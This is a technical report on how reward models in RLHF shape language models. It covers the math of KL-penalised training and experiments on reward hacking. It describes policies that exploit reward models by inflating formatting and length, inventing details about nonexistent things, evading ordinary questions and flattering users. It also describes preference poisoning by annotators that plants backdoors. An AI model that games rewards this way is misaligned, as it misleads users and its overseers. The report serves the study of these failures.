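# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they shape language models and how their preferences can be manipulated

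## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model until it produces answers that score highly. Most well-known chat assistants were trained with some version of this process.

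A network pretrained to predict the next word of text may do this well and still ignore instructions or make up facts. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer that could serve as a better training target. But people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model can learn to predict their choice.

Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions. Labellers preferred answers from the 2022 paper's InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

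### From a pretrained model to a trained policy

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the pretrained model to imitate the answers. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and used about 13,000 prompts. By 2025, OpenAI was taking its ideal answers from existing models as well as from people, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Stiennon and colleagues point out a weakness of imitation, which is that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a badly chosen synonym, since each is just a word that differs from the demonstration.

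Next, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The answers usually come from the fine-tuned model itself. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) sampled four answers per prompt and kept only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked ones. The labels record which answer was preferred, but not why. They are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

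To build the reward model, developers then typically take the fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They train this network on the preference pairs until it tends to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The reward model can be much smaller than the language model whose answers it will score. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. In a separate experiment, they trained reward models on some labellers' preferences and tested them on other labellers' preferences. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers who had supplied the training data and 69.6% of choices by the others,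 which is about as often as labellers agreed with each other.

The last step is policy optimisation. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and its frozen starting point, normally the SFT model, the reference model. The policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, so an error in the reward model can affect many thousands of scores before anyone looks at the result. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one or two billion parameters for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 307,200 scored answers in one run.

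Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and retraining the reward model on them. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from the supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Turning comparisons into scores

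The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B on the same prompt as

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference in scores is the log-odds of the preference. During training the reward model pays a loss on each pair,

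loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and developers minimise its average over the dataset. Some values make the scale concrete:

| Score gap r(A) − r(B) | Probability that A wins | Loss when A is the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores thus means a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. A pair that the reward model ranks the wrong way round adds a large loss and changes the model's weights a lot, while a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 3 has little effect on either. When labellers disagree, the gap that minimises the average loss depends on how they split. If 73 in 100 prefer response A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 higher.

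The loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% probability that the first answer is preferred as scores of −2 and −3, and adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and 2 for a limerick therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. Since the zero point is arbitrary, developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. To compare several reward models, Wang and colleagues rescaled each one against the same pool of answers.

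The loss has no term for quality itself. It falls when the score rises with any feature that is more common in winning answers, whether that feature is accuracy or a bulleted list. This is true even if the labellers didn't care about the bullets and liked something else that tended to come with them.

### The training objective

Reinforcement learning could in principle maximise the score alone. In practice developers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model. The policy π is trained to maximise

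E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy has written, E the average over both, and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would seldom have written. The weight β fixes the price of that movement.

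An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model writes one at a time), so small changes to each token's probability compound. If the policy makes each token of a 500-token answer 10% more likely than the reference model would, the log-ratio for the whole answer is about 48. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 2.4 points, enough to cancel a large advantage in score. At β = 0.005, the value in the main runs of Wang and colleagues, the penalty is 0.24 points.

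Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on, since the model's scores are less reliable on other text. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means optimising the score past the point where true quality levels off or starts to fall. They also tried a term that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because the policy had become worse at some standard language tasks.

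### Policy gradients, best-of-n and direct preference optimisation

Policy-gradient methods work by trial and error. They make an answer slightly more likely if its reward was higher than expected and slightly less likely if it was lower, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both OpenAI teams used, trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward. Both teams started the critic from a copy of the reward model. PPO also clips each update so that a single batch cannot move the policy far.

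REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the critic, which saves memory. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. In the formula given by *Aligning to What?* (2025), each reward already includes the KL penalty. If four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first beats the average of the others by 1.33, so the update pushes its probability up. The last falls short by the same amount and is pushed down, while the middle two equal the average of the others and get no push. *Back to Basics* (2024) reported that RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model tested, and Wang and colleagues still used it for their 2026 runs.

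Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a close relative, compares each answer's score with the mean for its whole group and, in its original form, divides the difference by the group's spread. NVIDIA used GRPO to train the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The algorithm needs only a score for each answer. In mathematics, a program can supply the score by checking the result, while NVIDIA and others use scores from a learned grader. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true only when a program does the scoring. Both RLOO and GRPO subtract an average over answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley-Terry scores cancels out.

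Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the reference model, but the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. Sixteen times the computation therefore allows only a fairly modest increase in divergence. For that reason, researchers like to use best-of-n to test what a reward model prefers before any learning has taken place. Developers also use it to prepare data. For the chat portion of the fine-tuning set in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several answers from another company's model, GLM-5, and used a reward model to select the best. A reward model's preferences can thus influence a language model during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins.

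Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution that relates the scores to the best policy's probabilities, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation to replace the score with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out how substituting this quantity into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without sampling or reinforcement learning. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score gap is 0.14 and the implied preference for the chosen answer is 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. DPO leaves no scoring network to inspect or adjust, but the preference pairs still shape the policy, so altering them alters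 the model.

### Where learned rewards are used now

In 2022, the standard source of reward was a network that outputs a single number, but by 2026 there were competing methods. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside two of them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. With rubric rewards, a language model checks an answer against written criteria, and the system combines its verdicts into a number.

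For tasks with a checkable result, programs that check the answer have largely replaced the reward model. The open models Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose checkpoints Wang and colleagues examined, were trained on preference pairs with DPO and then, in a final stage without a reward model, on verifiable rewards. Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer that a program can check, so training for them still relies on some learned judgement. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it trains ChatGPT's models with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, but it did not specify which of these signals come from learned networks.

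The larger change is to the learned judge itself, which can now be a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of an answer before giving its score or ranking. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes giving up single-number reward models altogether. Simple rules and test cases grade whatever is easy to verify, and a generative reward model grades everything else using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model and is trained to judge and answer at the same time. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this arrangement gives robust scores and needs far fewer human labels.

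For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA sampled answers to each prompt, had a separate Qwen model with 235 billion parameters compare every pair, and turned the results into rewards. NVIDIA built a larger reward model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* because larger policies had increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA reports that having the reward model reason before scoring reduced the problem but left substantial failures. The new reward model was used to train a specialist chat model over several rounds. It influenced the released model indirectly, because NVIDIA then trained the final model to match the word choices of more than ten specialists, including the chat model.

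*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the shopping company Shopee, used a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters, which was trained on a fixed set of preferences and then frozen. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and gave it a 1 if it was at least as good or a 0 if it was worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also found that scalar models improved only marginally up to 70 billion parameters, while generative models improved a good deal between 7 and 32 billion.

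A judge that writes out its reasons can still be unsafe to optimise against. *R-Align* (2026) took two generative judges whose accuracy on three standard benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point and trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but under one judge the policy's measured performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. A language-model grader with a rubric can therefore have the same problem as a scalar network. This report counts such a grader as a reward model whenever developers train a policy against its scores, but not when it only measures a finished model.

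### Who can influence the preferences

Annotators are the most direct source of a reward model's preferences. Rando and Tramèr (2023) note in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that, in the dataset of human comparisons Anthropic released in 2022, the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. This gives a dishonest annotator room for preference poisoning, which means planting pairs that teach the reward model a preference the attacker wants. Honest annotators also influence what the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to align it with human values in general.

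Users contribute prompts and, in some systems, ratings of responses. The InstructGPT team drew most of its prompts from customers and capped them at 200 per user. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, then withdrew the update within days.

AI models, rather than people, now do much of the labelling. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank the answers in their experiments, and Wang and colleagues had two existing reward models label 111,515 pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models scored each answer on every criterion of a rubric, and the developers trained their own grader on the median. Using the median reduces the effect of any single model's quirks, but it doesn't remove quirks that most of the models share.

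Whoever publishes a dataset can influence every model trained on it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* trained its reward model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, along with votes from the comparison site LMArena and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused the same data a few months later. A company that trains models for others on its own machines handles the preference pairs, the scores and the code that computes the reward, and could change any of them.

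Developers have the most control, and they exercise it at nearly every step. They write the labelling instructions. For InstructGPT, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Developers also set the weight of each reward signal. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA adjusted rewards for length and added a bonus for concise, good-quality answers. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* accepts written principles, so its developers can change what it rewards between rounds without retraining it. The policy also has some influence, since annotators usually compare answers it generated.

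## How a reward model's preferences become a language model's behaviour

A reward model influences the policy only through the scores it gives to the policy's own answers. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers that flatter the user, training will make flattery more common. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate the size of the increase.

### The policy that training aims for

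Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y. The KL-penalised objective is then

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers. Now construct a new set of probabilities. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

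Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so the only way to raise this quantity is to shrink the KL divergence between π and π*, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical. The best policy under the penalty is therefore π*, the reference model with every answer reweighted by exp(r/β), known as an exponential tilt. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that Z takes a lot of computation even to estimate, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning is a way to approach π* without computing it.

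For any two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Only the difference in score matters, as in the reward model's own loss, and its effect depends heavily on β. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.05 means that a labeller would pick answer A about 51% of the time. At β = 0.25, that gap multiplies A's odds against B by 1.22. At β = 0.005, it multiplies them by about 22,000. In principle, a preference barely visible among labellers can become a near certainty in the policy when β is small.

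*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Without a penalty there is no prior, and the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because any probability given to the second-best answer lowers the average score. Korbak and colleagues list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers had seen fluency or diversity fall this way.

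On their reading, a policy can fail because the target π* is bad or because training doesn't reach it. A policy that flatters everyone may closely copy a bad target, in which case a better training algorithm would produce more flattery.

### How much a feature's frequency changes

Let f(y) stand for some feature of an answer, either a count, such as the number of headings, or a 1 or 0 for present or absent. Averaging f under the tilted policy and subtracting its average under the reference model gives

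E*[f] − E_ref[f] = Cov_ref(f, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this as a theorem. The covariance is positive when answers that have more of the feature also tend to get larger multipliers. If the score differences are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the expression simplifies to the first-order rule,

change in f ≈ Cov_ref(f, r) / β.

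A feature's frequency changes in proportion to the feature's covariance with reward among answers to the same prompt. For a set of prompts, the change is proportional to the average of these covariances. Pooling all the answers before computing the covariance would give the wrong result, because scores for different prompts are not comparable.

If a feature is either present or absent, and appears in a share p of answers, its covariance with the score is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average score of answers with the feature and the average score of answers without it.

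Suppose flattery appears in 20% of the reference model's answers and adds 0.5 to an answer's score, and nothing else affects the scores. At β = 0.25, this bonus multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or 7.39. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so 65% of answers flatter. The first-order rule gives 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 52%. If flattery adds only 0.05 to the score, both methods give about 23%.

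| Extra reward for flattery | β | Relative multiplier | Flattery at the optimum | First-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.39 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 180% |

The rule's estimate in the middle row is too low because it holds p(1 − p) fixed at its starting value of 0.16. As flattery spreads, this factor rises to a maximum of 0.25 when half the answers flatter, so growth speeds up before it slows down. In the last row, the rule gives an impossible number. The rule is reliable for small changes. It also reliably predicts the direction of larger changes when the scores within each group are close together.

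The first-order rule can predict the wrong direction when scores vary a lot within a group. Suppose that plain answers all score 0, while 90% of flattering answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score 1. Flattering answers score lower on average, so the rule predicts less flattery. But at β = 0.25, the answers that score 1 get a multiplier of 55, and flattery rises from 20% to 59% of answers. At β = 2, it falls slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case. A reward model that gives a behaviour lower scores on average can therefore still encourage it through a few very high scores, particularly when the penalty is weak.

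Shapira and colleagues also trace the score difference back to the labellers. They assume unlimited preference data that fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the average score gap between flattering and plain answers equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the flattering one. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to labellers choosing the flattering answer over an otherwise equal plain one 62% of the time, and a gap of 0.05 corresponds to 51%. But labellers can favour flattery in most pairs and still produce a reward model that gives it lower scores on average. For example, if they choose the flattering answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11.

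Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but only the ranking of the answers matters. If U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the feature changes by n · Cov(f, U^(n−1)). If every flattering answer outscored every plain one, best-of-4 would select a flattering answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 97% of the time, whether the margin in score was 0.5 or 0.05.

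Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n to test whether score gaps predict the direction of change. For factual questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sorted the prompts by this gap and ran best-of-n with a different policy. Increasing n made agreement more common on prompts where it had scored higher and less common where it had scored lower. This supports the rule's prediction about the direction of change but not about its size, and only for selection, not learning. They also found that a PPO-trained model agreed with mistaken users more often than the supervised model it started from.

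### Features that never appear, and features that appear together

If the policy never produces a feature, p is zero, and no reward can make it grow, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero. A real language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the optimal policy could in theory often produce text that the reference model almost never writes. But the policy is trained only on answers it samples. In a run that scores 307,200 answers, a phrase with a starting frequency of one in ten million will probably never appear.

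A rare feature is also slow to learn. RLOO and GRPO compare answers within a group, so a group provides no information about a feature that all of its answers lack. With eight answers per prompt, a feature found in 1% of answers appears in about 8% of groups. A feature present in every answer causes the same problem, because there is no answer without it for comparison. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about confident models. If the reference model gives the correct answer whatever the user suggests, agreement with the user's mistake has little room to grow.

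Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore limit which of a reward model's preferences can take effect. This limit can move during training, because a feature can become more common even if it doesn't raise the score itself. Suppose exclamation marks appear in 60% of flattering answers and 10% of plain ones, and don't affect the reward model's score. In the earlier example, exclamation marks start out in 20% of answers. When flattery rises to 65%, they rise to 42%. The covariance rule includes this effect because answers with exclamation marks score higher on average, even though the exclamation marks don't raise the scores.

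### Feature price

To find out what a reward model itself rewards, researchers can edit an answer and score it again. The feature price is the average drop in a reward model's score when one feature is deleted from an answer and all else is kept:

price of feature k = E[r(x, y) − r(x, y without k)].

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how formatting affects a reward model's score by deleting it from 18,537 answers from trained policies. Deleting headings and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, or 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. The two kinds of formatting partly substitute for each other, so an answer that loses only one keeps most of the score it gets from formatting. Deleting both lowered a stronger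 evaluator's score by only 0.216, less than half the reward model's drop.

A feature's direct effect on reward, meaning how much the reward changes when only that feature changes, helps identify which feature is responsible for a high score. The feature's covariance with reward is a better guide to what the policy will do, including when developers edit the reward model. In the flattery example, exclamation marks have no direct effect on reward but still become more common because they covary with it. Length has no well-defined direct effect, because nobody can change a response's length and keep everything else the same.

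The same experiments showed an exception to the pattern of features rising together. Headings and list markers tend to appear in the same answers. When the researchers raised the reward for headings, list markers also became more common early in training, by 0.27 standard deviations. But when they raised the reward for list markers, headings became less common, by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers think the two are substitutes under the reward model, so extra list markers reduced the reward gained from headings. Both effects faded by step 200.

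### How far training gets

Training would end at the tilted policy if it ran perfectly. A single update moves the policy only slightly, changing a feature by roughly the step size times the feature's covariance with reward under the current policy. At the start, β has no effect because the policy still matches the reference model and the penalty is zero. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty grows until it cancels the effect of the reward.

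In the forecasting paper, Wang and colleagues tested this by increasing the reward for headings and list markers and continuing training for 400 steps at several values of β. Early on, formatting increased at about the same rate for every β, as expected. Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the eventual increase, but the fitted value rose only from 3.9 to 7.4 extra formatting elements per answer. The researchers suggest that the optimiser also keeps the policy closer to its starting point, perhaps because of finite step sizes or the clipping of updates. This is a conjecture, and it did not fit runs in which they reduced the reward instead. Real policies therefore stop short of the extreme frequencies that the tilt formula gives at small β, but they can still move far from where they started.

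### An experiment with two equally accurate reward models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues studied what small policies learn from reward models that are equally accurate but have different preferences. One policy started from Qwen3-1.7B and the other from Llama-3.2-1B, and both first received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 conversations. They also built one reward model on each of these pretrained networks. Models from a third family, OLMo 2, generated some of the answers in the preference data and were also used in the best-of-n tests.

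As a stand-in for true quality, the team used the average score of two larger, stronger reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This average is the gold reward, while the score that the policy is trained on is the proxy reward. The two gold models' scores had a correlation of 0.925. As a check, the team had two Gemma 4 models judge 444 pairs of answers. One agreed with the gold reward on 85% of the pairs and the other on 86%.

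The gold models had also labelled the preference pairs, so each small reward model was learning to imitate the gold reward from a limited sample. The Qwen reward model was more accurate than the Llama one when both were trained on the same data. To make the comparison fair, the team trained the Qwen model on 3,000 pairs and the Llama model on 20,000, after which both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then trained each policy against each reward model three times.

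In every combination the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off. The team calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match:

unmatched share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward).

A value of 0 means all of the gain was real, and a value above 1 means quality fell. After 600 steps, the share was 41% for the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model and 43% with the Llama reward model. For the Llama policy, it was 61% with the Qwen reward model and 66% with the Llama one. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the Llama policy's weaker starting point, which they think left less real quality to gain. In one Qwen run, the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, so the early gains were mostly real. Much of the policies' later training was wasted, but gold reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its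 peak, which Wang and colleagues credit to the KL penalty.

#### Where the extra reward came from

To find out what earned the unmatched reward, the team wrote eight rules for deleting features such as formatting, closing summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources, then rescored the answers. For the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% for either policy, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. Best-of-n selection from the untrained Qwen policy showed no such effect for formatting, so the policy learned this use of formatting during reinforcement learning.

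The eight rules together explained 6% to 30% of the unmatched gain, and length was associated with another 14% to 30%. The largest length figure came from the Qwen policy with the Llama reward model, where the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The length estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting, but at least half of the unmatched gain had to come from something else.

The experiment found no sign that a policy exploits a reward model more easily when both come from the same pretrained network. In best-of-n tests, reward models did score answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the gold reward justified, compared with reward models from other families. But policies trained on a same-family reward model did not turn more of their gain into unmatched reward. At equal KL divergence, the difference in the unmatched share was 0.002 (95%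 interval −0.100 to 0.101). A simple reason is that a bonus applied equally to all of a policy's answers is a constant, which cancels out in the tilt formula.

The amount of preference data made a much larger difference. With best-of-64, the unmatched share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

#### Invented facts and unanswered questions

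The team then tested two behaviours that no deletion rule could isolate. They asked about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws, novels and towns with made-up names. An honest answer is that the model cannot verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions, first neutrally and then with a hint from the user, such as suggesting that a wrong answer might be right. A Gemma 4 model labelled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

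| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Neutral questions unanswered | Neutral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before reinforcement learning) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | none (before reinforcement learning) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
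| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The supervised models already invented details most of the time. After training with the Qwen reward model, they did so almost always. With the Llama reward model, they invented details far less often, but they left most ordinary questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer. The Llama policy's accuracy on neutral questions fell from 35% to 2%. Accuracy fell in all four combinations.

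The two reward models had identical accuracy on held-out pairs, so accuracy could not predict that one would produce confident invention and the other evasion. Their scores on particular kinds of answer were more informative. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty by 0.46 standard deviations for one policy and 0.73 for the other. The Llama reward model gave no advantage to invented details in the Qwen policy's answers. After training, it scored them 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations below honest uncertainty. These differences compare the average scores of different answers and don't isolate the effect of invention, because an invented detail can't be removed without changing the rest of the answer.

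One result fits the covariance rule less well. In the Llama policy's initial answers, the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet invention fell from 95% to 30% during training. A likely reason is that the policy could also give other kinds of answer. If answers that sent the user elsewhere scored higher than both, they could replace both. The covariance rule compares a feature with everything else the policy writes, so a comparison with one alternative can wrongly predict whether the feature will become more or less common. The training prompts also contained few questions of this kind, so behaviour learned on other prompts must have carried over, which a formula for one prompt at a time doesn't cover.

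Sycophancy, here meaning adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, did not grow. Before reinforcement learning, a wrong suggestion raised the share of answers that adopted it by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy, counting only responses that chose either the right answer or the suggested wrong one. Afterwards, the increase was between 49 and 67 points, and no combination of policy and reward model changed by more than 9 points. The figure for the Llama policy with the Llama reward model is very uncertain because that policy answered so few questions.

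Neither reward model favoured sycophancy. Responses that followed a wrong suggestion scored about the same as those that did not, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations, although the gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 lower. The first-order rule predicts little change when the covariance is near zero, and because the reward models largely failed to penalise this serious fault, it remained at about its original level after training. Wang and colleagues expect that sycophancy would grow with a reward model that favours agreement, as the public ones tested by Shapira and colleagues did on a substantial minority of prompts.

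#### How far the results reach

The policies and the reward models trained on preference pairs had between one and two billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants have, and all prompts were in English. Wang and colleagues also examined larger public models at successive stages of training. In Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, the share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the end of DPO. It then stayed flat through the final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards. This suggests that preference data also encourages formatting in larger models, but it doesn't show whether they would learn to invent facts or avoid questions.

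The reinforcement learning runs also used only one reward model from each family. The Qwen model was trained on 3,000 preference pairs and the Llama model on 20,000, so the difference in behaviour could come from pretraining, the amount of data or chance in a single training run. The gold reward is itself the output of two learned models from the same series. If they share a mistaken preference, the experiment counts it as quality, and the true unmatched share could be higher than 41% to 66%.

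## Unintended preferences in reward models and their effects in deployed systems

The two reward models in that experiment were trained on the same judges' labels and ranked held-out pairs equally well, yet they rewarded different behaviour. This can happen because the labels don't include the reason for a choice, and a winning answer usually differs from a losing one in several ways.

### Why more labels may not settle the reason

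Suppose a reward model gives an answer a points for being accurate and b points for containing a list. In every training pair, the chosen answer has both features and the rejected answer has neither. The score gap is then always a + b, and the loss depends only on that sum. A model with a = 2 and b = 0 fits the labels as well as one with a = 0 and b = 2, but a policy trained against the second would learn to write lists. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. That requires pairs in which an answer has one feature without the other, such as accurate prose against an inaccurate list.

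Real datasets contain some pairs like that, but often too few, and a network can detect a list far more easily than a false claim. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that preference data leaves the reward underdetermined at any sample size. It adds that features such as length are hard to tell apart from quality in the data because they usually carry some real information about quality and also correlate with one another.

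Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different policies, because training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. For instance, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### Length and formatting

To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. This resembles measuring a feature's effect on reward by deleting it, except that here the feature is added. They made answer pairs for 100 queries per feature and showed them to four public reward models, three commercial language models acting as judges, and human evaluators, three of whom voted on each pair.

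The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. Structure caused the least disagreement with the human majority, around 15% of pairs for the reward models, because people liked structure too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, adding more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

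The training data partly explains these preferences. All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model with no other information about the answers would minimise its loss by scoring the structured one 0.64 higher, which is the log-odds of 65.5%. At β = 0.25, this gap multiplies the odds of structure in the optimal policy by 13. For jargon, the gap is 0.18 and the multiplier is 2. Real reward models have other information about the answers, so these numbers only illustrate how policy optimisation can amplify a moderate imbalance in the data.

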